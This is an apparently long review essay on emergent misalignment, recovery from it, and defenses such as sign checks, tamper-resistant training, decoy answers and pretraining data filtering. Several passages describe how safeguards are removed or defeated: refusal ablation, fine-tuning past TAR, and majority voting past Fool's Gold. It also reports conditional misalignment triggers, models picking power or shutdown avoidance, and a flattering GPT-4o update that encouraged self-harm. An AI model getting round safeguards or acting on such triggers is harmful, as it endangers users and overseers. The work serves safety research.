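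If a behavior's rate is *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* afterwards, its score is

*Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)*

This score is the share of the possible increase that actually happened. Rises from 10 to 55 percent and from 60 to 80 percent both score 0.5.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's abilities, and a judge may mistake a confused answer for a malicious one. EMERGE therefore leaves out incoherent answers, records refusals separately, and uses programs that need no judge to test each model on science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. It flags a model whose measured ability falls by more than 5 percentage points while its misalignment rises. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behavior, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself can explain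 the harm.

Ministral-3-14B had the highest average misalignment score, 0.57, but it also lost 6.7 points of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be due to that loss. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability but scored only 0.22. Misalignment and lost ability still can't be separated perfectly, because a model can make a false factual claim when it has lost knowledge.

To compare EMERGE with the usual method, Domingues and colleagues also asked every fine-tuned model the eight original questions from Betley and colleagues. In 1,317 pairs of models, both models gave misaligned answers at the same rate. Yet the two models in a typical pair scored 0.28 apart on the behavior where they differed most, about four times the gap that chance variation in the test items would produce. Models trained on insecure code averaged a misaligned-answer rate of zero on the original questions, but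 their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

The single rate still accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in the eight scores. Much of the difference between these models is therefore in how misaligned they are overall, as one would expect from one general change of varying strength. The remaining 40 percent is harder to explain. The pairs include different starting models as well as different datasets, and two models may have learned different ideas of a villain in pretraining. The same change of character could then lead one to lie and the other to insult people. Each combination of model and dataset was also trained only once.

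EMERGE mixes two senses of harm. Its items about dangerous content and weapons count a refusal as good behavior, so they partly measure harmful compliance. Help with weapons of mass destruction increased least, and no model scored above 0.18 on it when averaged over the datasets. This fits Betley and colleagues' finding that misaligned models typically still refuse explicit harmful requests. None of the eight behaviors measures whether an agent would harm someone for its own gain.

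### Recovery and the length of the answers

If a single change makes a model harmful, reversing it should be quick. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 good examples to realign GPT-4o. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested reversal more thoroughly by training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again.

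At first, the model seemed to recover almost instantly. Misaligned answers fell sharply after forty safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not make the model harmful again. These early results could have suggested that a small amount of good data protects a model against later harmful data.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the near-instant recovery largely disappeared, and they could turn the model harmful again after realigning it. They did not establish why length matters so much, but 40 long answers may amount to more training than 40 short ones because they contain more tokens to learn from.

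Turner and others had reported that the learned weights abruptly change direction around the time misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues looked for the same turn and found one about 200 steps into the first round, but it did not coincide with the rise in harmful answers, and they saw no similar turn in the later rounds.

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, so "mirage" is too strong a word for it. Their experiments mainly used one model, one subject and eight test questions. They also did not repeat the GPT-4o experiment, in which the secure code closely resembled the insecure code in form, so length may not explain that recovery. But any claim about how few examples repair a model now needs a check that the good and bad examples differ only in whether they are good or bad.

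### Are easy repair and easy corruption the same fact?

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to think so. Fine-tuning moves a model's predictions toward the training data and therefore away from its current ones. If nearly all of the model's current answers are aligned, moving away from them mostly makes it less aligned.

Let *p* be the probability of an aligned answer. In the simplest version of their theory, in which aligned and misaligned answers have no words in common, the push away from the present state is

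*−p · a + (1 − p) · b*

where *a* measures how uniform the model's aligned answers are and *b* how uniform its misaligned answers are. A positive value pushes toward alignment. If *a* and *b* are equal, this becomes *a*(1 − 2*p*). At *p* = 0.9 the push is −0.8*a*, and at *p* = 0.1 it is +0.8*a*, so a very good model and a very bad one are equally unstable. The training data adds a pull of its own, which can strengthen this push or overcome it.

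In models with 2 to 8 billion weights, both safety training and harmful training wore off quickly once Huang and colleagues trained them on the opposite data. Safety training wore off faster when every refusal used the same template than when the answers varied. This is consistent with the formula, because identical refusals make *a* large. The results fit the theory, but the researchers could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size.

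Their next experiment shows that a model can return to its original behavior and still retain some effect of harmful training. They took models that had recovered from such training, chose versions whose alignment scores were roughly back to their original level, and trained them on the harmful data again. The longer the first harmful training had lasted, the faster the models relapsed.

The original safety training may also have a lasting effect. Askin and colleagues trained models to match the outputs of a "teacher" model on ordinary prompts. Aligned teachers returned misaligned models nearly to their original state, while misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. The comparison is somewhat uneven because some of the runs with misaligned teachers filtered out visibly harmful text. The researchers suggest the models returned to good behavior more easily because they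 had already had so much safety training.

Repeated cycles also cause problems, at least when the harm is compliance with harmful requests. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) alternately removed and restored the safeguards of open-weight models. Over successive rounds, both steps became harder and the models' ordinary abilities declined. Repeatedly making and reversing a single internal change should not have had these effects.

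Some repairs work on harmful models regardless of which training caused the harm, but others do not. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any of their 12 combinations of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it. But *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a repair exercise that helped a model trained on unpopular preferences and another trained on risky financial advice, but not one trained on bad medical advice. The exercise teaches an ability that the harmful training had weakened in the first two models but not in the third. Training the models to recognize their own writing, an ability that all three datasets had weakened, made all three models less misaligned.

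Even a repair that works for every model is weaker evidence than it seems that a single internal change caused the harm. Safety training teaches good behavior across all subjects, so a few good examples might restore that behavior whatever form the harm had taken. Corruption and repair are both easy because the model keeps the machinery for both helpful and harmful answers, and a little training changes which kind it gives. This would be true whether the harm came from one internal change or several.

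### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would start from one model and vary the subject and format of the training data independently. One dataset might contain bad medical advice in conversation, another the same advice as code, and two more would contain bad computer security advice in the same two formats. Every harmful answer would have a good counterpart of the same length. Researchers would train several copies of the model on each dataset and compare them at the same overall rate of misaligned answers, so that they would not mistake a stronger effect for a different kind of effect.

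Before training, researchers would choose one candidate for the shared change, such as Nadaf's directions for a reckless speaker, and block it during training on every dataset. The model would still need to be able to learn the narrow bad behavior, which Nadaf's block prevented. If the block stopped the harm from spreading in both code and conversation, and copies trained without the block had similar scores to one another on EMERGE's eight behaviors, one change would be the better explanation. If the block worked only for some formats, and the scores also varied by format, the harm would look like ordinary learning from particular data.

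The researchers could also test how readily a repaired model relapses. They would repair a model that had learned bad medical advice and then train it on insecure code. If both datasets cause harm through the same internal change, the repaired model should turn harmful faster than a copy that never had the medical training. If the model learned only from particular examples, the earlier training should speed up relapse much less when the new data is code than when it is more bad medical advice.

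## Protecting the objective from change

A small amount of harmful training can turn a helpful model into a harmful one, whether it makes one internal change or several. One response is to protect the parts of the model that can change. The change may come from a mistake in the developer's code, from someone who wants a harmful system, or from training for an innocent purpose that also shifts the model's behavior.

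### Catching a reversed sign

A programmer who reverses a reward by mistake, as happened with GPT-2, may not notice the error from a graph of the reward. Training raises whatever number the code supplies, so the graph climbs whether or not the reward is reversed. A useful check has to compare that number with something the faulty code hasn't affected.

A sign check can use a few pairs of texts with an obvious ranking. Before training, the developer runs them through the whole reward calculation and confirms that the better text in each pair scores higher. In the earlier three-continuation example, the reward model gave +1 to cheerful text and −3 to explicit text, so a test of the reward model alone would have found no problem. A test of the final score would have returned −1 and +3. The penalty for moving away from the pretrained model is zero when training starts, so it needs its own test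 on a copy of the model that has already moved a little.

With a range check, the developer monitors the average score that the reward model gives to ordinary output during training and stops the run if the average leaves a set range. In the same example, the pretrained model averages 0.87. Training on the intended objective raises this to 0.99, while training on the reversed one lowers it to −2.8, so a floor of zero would catch the error. But the check would not detect a reward model that had learned the wrong preferences.

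Short trial runs can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for, if someone reads the output. A person who reads 20 answers has an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one bad answer if one in ten is bad, but only a 2 percent chance if one in a thousand is. A trial run will therefore expose a reversed sign but probably not a rare fault.

The people who rate a model's output may see trouble before the engineers do. Ziegler and colleagues suggested an Andon cord that would let any rater stop training. A false alarm need not do much harm if the system only pauses and keeps the latest weights. Raters would have to know what counts as an emergency. GPT-2's raters had instructions for handling a single obscene continuation, but not for a model that wrote nothing else. The cord is also useless if no person reads the answers because a program or another model does all the scoring.

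### An objective whose reversal is not the worst outcome

All these checks can fail, so Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, asked what would happen if they did. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), he recommends that designers keep an advanced AI far from any design that would produce a "hyperexistential" outcome, meaning one worse than the quick death of everyone.

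Let *V* be a function that ranks outcomes exactly as human values do. Changing one sign turns an agent that maximizes *V* into one that maximizes −*V*, which seeks the worst possible outcome for people. Most other objectives are less dangerous to reverse because they don't specify that outcome. An agent that maximizes *V* can also be extorted, since *V* identifies the most effective threat against it.

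Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the agent's objective, making it *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* makes the worst possible event the appearance of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If an error reverses *U*, the agent fills the universe with such papers. Everyone still dies, but nobody suffers a worse fate.

He then explains why the decoy would fail. A capable agent would realize that nobody would make these papers if its objective didn't mention them, so the best way to prevent them is to leave *W* out of any successor it designs, which removes the protection. A possible repair is to choose an event that would occasionally happen anyway, and give it so little weight that the agent spends only a little effort on preventing it.

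A decoy might work in ordinary fine-tuning, where the problem with successors doesn't arise because the model has no control over how it is rewarded. Suppose the pretrained model in the example writes a passage entirely in capital letters once in a thousand attempts, and the developer trains the reward model to give such passages a score of −6. Under the reversed objective, the ideal model would write capitals about 97 percent of the time and explicit text about 2 percent, compared with 95 percent explicit text without the decoy. The decoy must be part of the reward model's own scoring, because a bug could reverse that score and leave a separately added term unchanged. Even with the decoy, a real run might settle on explicit text first, since it starts out ten times as common as capitals.

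Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out of early advanced systems. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators hadn't approved. If people labeled examples for it, they would label both death and fates worse than death "bad". Reversing such an objective could still kill everyone, but it wouldn't single out anything worse.

The drawback is that the AI can't learn human values in general, which would make it a poorer helper. Coarse labels have a drawback even in the small example. If the reward model gives explicit text the same score as neutral text, it does much less damage in the rare run where a fault reverses the objective. But in every correct run, explicit text then makes up 0.15 percent of the output, about 400 times as much as with the finer scores.

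The proposal may also not address a realistic danger. An AI trained from the start on a reversed reward would probably be incompetent long before it was dangerous, and its developers could switch it off. That safeguard is weaker if someone trains an already capable model on a new reward, as happened with GPT-2. A bigger difficulty is that large language models learn during pretraining what people fear most, so a developer who keeps that knowledge out of the reward can hardly keep it out of the model.

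Yudkowsky doesn't extend the principle to ordinary catastrophes. He argues that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it, much as a calculator that answers 34 is close to one that answers −34. For ordinary catastrophes, designers can only prevent the error.

### Locks on a robot's rules

An attacker reverses the sign on purpose and will look for a way around any check. Vanderelst and Winfield warn that if users can adjust the ethical settings of a robot like their laboratory assistant, a user or a support engineer may choose dangerous ones, by mistake or deliberately. They would therefore build the rules in and give neither group access. This does not stop a dishonest manufacturer. They see no technical remedy for that, only the fear of a scandal and pressure from published standards.

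One suggested defence against hackers is to strongly encrypt the robot's rules, but the robot has to decrypt them to use them, so the key must be within its reach. The robot could also confirm its rules with a secure server. If the confirmation fails, it switches off its explicit ethics and keeps operating.

This fallback limits the damage from a failed check. If the robot's ethics are turned off, the human in the shell game would guess and win about half the time, whereas an aggressive robot would make her lose. But an attacker who only wants to deprive her of help could block the connection to the server. Vanderelst and Winfield expect that determined hackers would steal the keys, so they conclude that engineering alone can't guarantee security.

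The argument that a few explicit rules make a robot easier to turn into a weapon is persuasive when the harm requires understanding the victim, as in the shell game. It is weaker for crude harm, because an attacker who controls a driverless car's steering can cause a crash without an ethical module.

Chat models are a partial counterexample, because small changes removed most of their refusals even though they have no short list of rules to rewrite. Researchers did this by deleting a single direction or by training on one prompt.

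### Training against simulated attacks

With an open-weight model, an attacker doesn't have to break in. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024) tried to build resistance to tampering into the weights with TAR, the method that Hossain and colleagues later tested.

TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard and repeats one cycle hundreds of times. A copy of the model undergoes a simulated attack, such as 64 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text. The method measures how far the attack succeeded and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would succeed less. If *θ* stands for the weights, training minimizes

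*λ₁ · average of T(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · K(θ)*

where *T* is high when a simulated attack has worked, *K* is high when the unattacked model has lost ordinary ability, and *λ₁* and *λ₂* set the balance between them. Tracing how each original weight affects the model 64 steps later would take too much computation. TAR therefore works out which adjustment would have helped the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

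The choice of *T* matters a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. They had more success training attacked copies to be as uncertain as possible about each next token of hazardous text.

On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25 percent, undefended Llama-3-8B scored 70.5. The TAR version averaged 35.2 percent after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, while four other defenses ended between 61 and 66. TAR also lowered the model's score on questions from other subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. It protected refusal less well. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model, and Hossain and colleagues' attacks later succeeded against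 TAR too.

TAR trains a model to resist the attacks its developers thought of, but someone with the weights can try different data, step sizes and methods until one works. The developer can't change a copy the attacker already has. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, found it less reliable against LoRA-style attacks and unusual step sizes.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for pessimism in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They treat such defenses as ways of slowing fine-tuning. For example, a developer can rescale some weights and add layers to compensate, so the model's answers stay the same but training works only in tiny steps. They prove that an attacker who understands a defense in this broad class can restore the original speed by making the model somewhat larger. In their tests, TAR's protection of biological knowledge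 failed after roughly a hundred training steps of ordinary size. Slower fine-tuning may still protect against accidental misuse.

### Making the stolen answers unreliable

In Fool's Gold, published in August 2026, Russinovich assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal, and makes the answers that follow unreliable. The method first removes refusal from the original model, collects its hazardous answers and writes a decoy for each. The decoy keeps the tone and layout of the answer but falsifies one critical detail. Training then uses the model in two states. With the refusal direction subtracted from its activations, the model learns to produce the decoys. With the direction in place, it learns to keep its original refusals and its original behavior on harmless requests. The loss is

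*L = L(decoys, refusal removed) + L(refusals, refusal intact) + 2 · KL(harmless requests, refusal intact)*

In a second stage, the model without refusal writes 16 answers to each request, and preference optimization favors the flawed ones over the usable ones.

A harmless test shows that one set of weights can learn such a switch. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to print a fixed marker only while its refusal direction was missing. The released version printed it in 0.55 percent of answers before a real attack and 99.98 percent after. With ordinary training on the marker, the rate instead fell from 78 percent before the attack to 0.14 percent after.

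The defense worked best in Qwen3-14B, where 90 percent of answers after an attack were fatally flawed, compared with 19 percent without the defense. Qwen3.5-9B reached only 20 percent and was the only model to miss the 40 percent target. The side effects in ordinary use were small but uneven. Refusal rates and mathematics scores barely changed, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b became about 5 percentage points more likely to state a wrong value when asked about harmless laboratory procedures.

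An attacker can get around the defense by asking many times. Russinovich took 64 answers to each request and kept the most common value for every detail. On 24 test requests, this produced a fully usable procedure 8 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 62.5 percent for Qwen3.5-27B. Outside information also helps the attacker. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on 100 hazardous answers from another model cut its share of fatally flawed answers from 83 to 30 percent.

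The defense works only if it is applied before a model's first release, because an attacker can otherwise use the undefended version. It also does nothing against jailbreak prompts, which don't change the weights. The size of the effect is uncertain. A language model judged the flaws, and correcting its judgments with those of a human expert roughly halved the estimated benefit.

A procedure that doesn't work can still be dangerous. The judge considered 6.9 percent of the defended models' answers potentially more hazardous, compared with 1.3 percent of the flawed answers that undefended models gave. People share modified models, so someone who innocently downloads one could receive confident falsehoods without knowing why. Russinovich has released none of the defended models and says a release would need a warning to users. Someone could also use the same technique to hide misleading behavior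 in a model for worse purposes.

### Drift during fine-tuning

A customer who fine-tunes a model on flawed data may accidentally cause emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares defenses that a company could apply while customers fine-tune models on its servers.

Two of the defenses penalize change, one in the model's predictions (the KL penalty) and the other in its activations. Two more supply the bad trait from outside, so that training does less to build it into the weights. One adds an "evil" pattern to the activations during training and removes it afterwards, and the other gives the model a system prompt with instructions to be evil. The remaining defense mixes ordinary questions and good answers into the training data.

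Kaczér and colleagues improved on random mixing by choosing examples with a high value of

*s = (L_mis − L_good) / (L_good + ε)*

where *L_mis* is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on the answer, *L_good* is the loss of a well-behaved model, and *ε* is a small constant. A high value means that the misaligned models find the answer much less likely, so learning it should pull a model away from them. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers removed those.

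The table shows how often a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to general questions after training on bad medical advice. The other columns show the effect on harmless learning. The arithmetic task gives symbols such as + and × new meanings. The mathematics scores come from a smaller model after reinforcement learning.

| Defense | Misaligned answers | Redefined arithmetic | School mathematics |
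|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 37.7% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Penalty on changed activations | 20.2% | 37.7% | not tested |
| "Evil" pattern during training | 0.2% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| "Evil" system prompt | 9.8% | 38.4% | 91.0% |
| 5% added examples, random | 4.4% | 38.2% | 91.3% |
| 5% added examples, selected | 1.5% | 38.5% | not tested |

The KL penalty kept the model from learning the redefined arithmetic, because that task requires answers the original model would never give. It did no damage on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. The "evil" pattern worked best against misalignment, but it lowered the mathematics score below the 66.3 percent that the smaller model had before training. Selected examples gave the best overall balance and required about 5 percent more training data. They did not stop the model from learning the bad medical advice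 itself, which still appeared in about half of its answers to medical questions.

A low rate of misaligned answers to general questions can also be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good chat answers. When 90 percent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25 percent when a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of a Python string. With that prompt, it was still 22 percent when only 20 percent of the data was insecure code.

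The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Training on good examples afterwards also left such triggers in place, even with 10,000 examples. After training with a prompt that permitted bad behavior, innocent prompts of a similar form could trigger that behavior.

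Kaczér and colleagues asked their questions in three formats, which would reveal some but not all triggers of this kind. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the defenses useful because they usually lower the rate of harm even when the trigger is present. A company that relies on the defenses should test the model on questions that resemble the customer's data, which requires knowing what the data contains.

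### Values from pretraining

If fine-tuning can easily shift a model's behavior, developers might try to instill good behavior earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. One version's training data included millions of synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes decision and chose well.

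The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options. The bad option typically offered an AI some advantage, such as more power or a way to avoid shutdown. Of the evidence so far, this test comes closest to measuring harm in the sense of an agent pursuing its own gain to a person's detriment. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45 percent of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9 percent of the time. On scenarios that no document had covered, the rates were 40 and 6 percent. After identical further training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model's rate fell from 45 to 34 percent and the other model's stayed at 9 percent.

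Removing most text about AI from the training data helped less than adding documents did, lowering the 45 percent to 31. This is some evidence against the idea that a model is safer if it knows less about bad outcomes, because many of the added documents describe the bad option and explain why the AI rejects it. But the experiment didn't test the case Yudkowsky worries about, in which a model's objective is reversed.

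The added documents lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Developers don't have to repeat all of pretraining, since adding the documents in the last 1 percent gave most of the benefit. However, choosing the better of two options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and the models were too small to be tested on long tasks. The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues later fine-tuned the models on harmful data.

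### Who holds the weights

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers also controls the training code. It can check signs, pause a run, add selected examples to a customer's data and refuse to load weights that don't match a cryptographically signed copy. Outsiders can't switch these protections off without breaking in. They can still write jailbreak prompts, which TAR's training doesn't target and Fool's Gold doesn't affect. For such a company, TAR and Fool's Gold would therefore matter mainly if someone stole the weights.

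Once the weights are public, anyone who fine-tunes the model can leave out the KL penalty and the added examples, and a server can't protect a copy that runs without contacting it. Sign checks ensure that the developer releases the model it meant to release, but they don't stop an attacker from deliberately writing a harmful reward.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights gets only the safeguards the developer built into them. TAR can delay a careless or poorly equipped attacker, and Fool's Gold can mislead one who can't check the answers against another source. In Tice and colleagues' tests, values from pretraining survived harmless further training, which is useful when the person doing the training means well. A skilled attacker who has the weights and correct hazardous data can defeat TAR and largely undo Fool's Gold.

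## Limiting abilities, access and use

An attacker who controls a model's objective still depends on the machinery the developer built. Developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, keep other people from changing its weights, or control how customers use it.

### Leaving facts out of pretraining

A model can't reveal a fact it never learned and can't work out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of protection in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on all the text, and others on a version without most of the biology that might help someone build a biological weapon.

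The researchers used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects. Their stronger filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of these terms, between 8 and 10 percent of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

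O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46 percent on this test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model assessed each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated knowledge, common sense or reading.

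They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted for all 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier defenses had typically failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a rival defense, applied after pretraining, that scrambles how a model processes hazardous text.

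Ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals because the model already had the knowledge, but an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject. Ten thousand steps is still not many, and the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs). O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, so good training text may be harder to get than computing power. The hazard test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

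Much of the missing ability returns when the facts are in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract, because the filter had left their reading ability intact. Adding the rival defense blocked this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied abstracts.

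O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for the right paper could read it without the model's help. That is fair for simple lookups, and their questions were easy for anyone who had the abstract. The reply is less reassuring if a model can explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't otherwise follow it. The test didn't measure that ability.

### Filtering single words and larger models

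A harmless document can contain a few sentences on a dangerous subject, and a model can learn from them. GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology.

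Their main measure compares the computing power used to train two models:

*slowdown = C / C₀*

*C* is the amount used for the filtered model, and *C₀* is the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, removing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because many defenses look good only on small models.

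After token filtering, the largest models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They also resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as models treated with a leading method for removing knowledge after training. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which suggests that a model can learn when to refuse without understanding the dangerous subject.

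These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and a slowdown in predicting text doesn't show how much less help a person would get. OpenAI's results with a larger model were also less encouraging. For gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the larger one with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. With refusals removed from both, they performed about equally well in biology. This is evidence against halving the data, but much weaker evidence about removing nearly all of it, because half of a large scientific literature is still a lot of training material.

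Training on false information didn't help much either. O'Brien and colleagues mixed inaccurate documents about biological threats into the last stage of training, hoping the model would learn the wrong facts. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the model's score on the hazard test. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the model better at guessing the answers.

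### Facts and general skills

The details of an unusual laboratory procedure may appear in only a few documents, and they can't be reconstructed by common sense. Persuasion, however, appears throughout ordinary text, including advertisements, court speeches and letters between friends. Filtering it all out would leave a model knowing much less about people. Walter had to predict that you would pick the cup it pointed to, and the text that teaches a model to make such predictions also helps it mislead you. Planning is just as hard to filter out, since it appears in recipes, travel guides and computer programs.

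Filtering training data is also a poor way to change a model's tendencies. When earlier researchers removed toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the data, while being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evidence so far favors filtering entire fields of science or engineering. Filtering narrow scientific topics has worked less well, perhaps because a model can fill the gap from neighboring subjects.

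Filtering therefore mainly limits how much a model can help with harmful requests in subjects that depend on specialized facts. A filtered model that became hostile would know less about viruses, but it could still lie to its users. Filtering also does little to prevent a model from pursuing its own gain at someone's expense, because the skills for doing so are mostly general.

Mistakes in filtering are expensive, too. A developer may not discover that the filter missed something until a long training run has ended, and may then have to start again.

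### Who can change the weights

Access to a model ranges from a chat window to a full copy of the weights. Fine-tuning services fall in between. Customers supply the training data, but the company runs the training and keeps the resulting weights.

| | Chat access | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider can change | The prompt | The weights, by supplying training data | The weights, the activations and any filters around the model |
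| What the developer can watch | Requests and answers | Requests, answers and training data | Nothing on other people's computers |
| What the developer can do about a fault | Fix or withdraw the model | Fix or withdraw the model and its customized versions | Publish a better version, but not recall the old one |

The last row matters a lot when a problem appears after release. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI reverted to an earlier version. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models, which people download more than three million times a month.

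A fine-tuning service is safer than open weights only if the company running it uses its control. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through such a service. Harmless data can weaken safeguards too, so inspecting the training data isn't enough. The company can also test each customized model before the customer gets access and run separate filters on its answers, whereas an owner of open weights can switch such filters off.

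Developers can also move from one kind of access to another. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer offers limited access, watches how people use the model, and then decides whether to publish the weights.

### Fine-tuning for harm before release

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Testing only the finished model would have revealed little, because its refusals hid what it could do. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had good engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

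They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero while general ability stayed about the same. They then trained it to search the web and gave it specialized data to improve its ability in biology. Its weakest skill was finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another model, o3, insert errors into existing procedures for the first model to find.

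The modified model did very well on written questions about biology but worse than human experts at correcting procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside group, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model with web access.

OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the modified model didn't reach this level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. That conclusion and the comparison to other open-weight models contributed to the decision to release the original model.

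This is a much better test than counting refusals. The comparison with other models was also cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the competitors for harm and so probably underestimated them. But comparing each release with the models already available can miss gradual increases. If ten successive models each add 3 points to a danger score, each step looks small, but the total is 30 points. The fixed "High" threshold avoids this problem if the developer measures models against it well.

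The result also reflects only the tools and fine-tuning methods available in 2025. An attacker can connect the same weights to better search tools next year, or fine-tune them with a newer method, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model in response.

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are still months behind the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months, from studies published in 2024 and 2025. In mid-2025, OpenAI was treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. If the estimated gap held, open-weight models reached a similar general level by about mid-2026, though they could know less biology if their developers filtered the training data well. The reassuring result for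 gpt-oss therefore doesn't apply to the open-weight models of late 2026, which need their own tests.

### Searching for software flaws

Suppose a program copies incoming messages into memory without checking their length. A defender has to notice the flaw, prove it is real by writing a message that triggers it, and repair the code. An attacker has to notice the same flaw and write a message that exploits it. The two tasks require mostly the same skills, so a model that could do only the defender's part would be hard to build.

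To test gpt-oss for cybersecurity risk at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately flawed systems to find a hidden piece of text. People who want to defend computers also practice on these contests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training for ordinary security work could produce dangerous abilities as a by-product. Nearly the same training could produce the "harmful" version of a model and a security firm's helpful assistant, much as the view that only the objective differs would predict.

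The modified model did worse than o3, which OpenAI placed below its "High" level in cybersecurity. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues also judged that the leading models were well below expert attackers. Models have improved so much since then that this judgment is no longer a useful guide.

Filtering is unattractive here because a defender who knows nothing about attacks can't tell which flaws are urgent. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can help with closely connected abilities such as hacking and defense. This leaves the developer to control use, which it can do by asking who the user is, whose software they want to examine and what they will do with the results.

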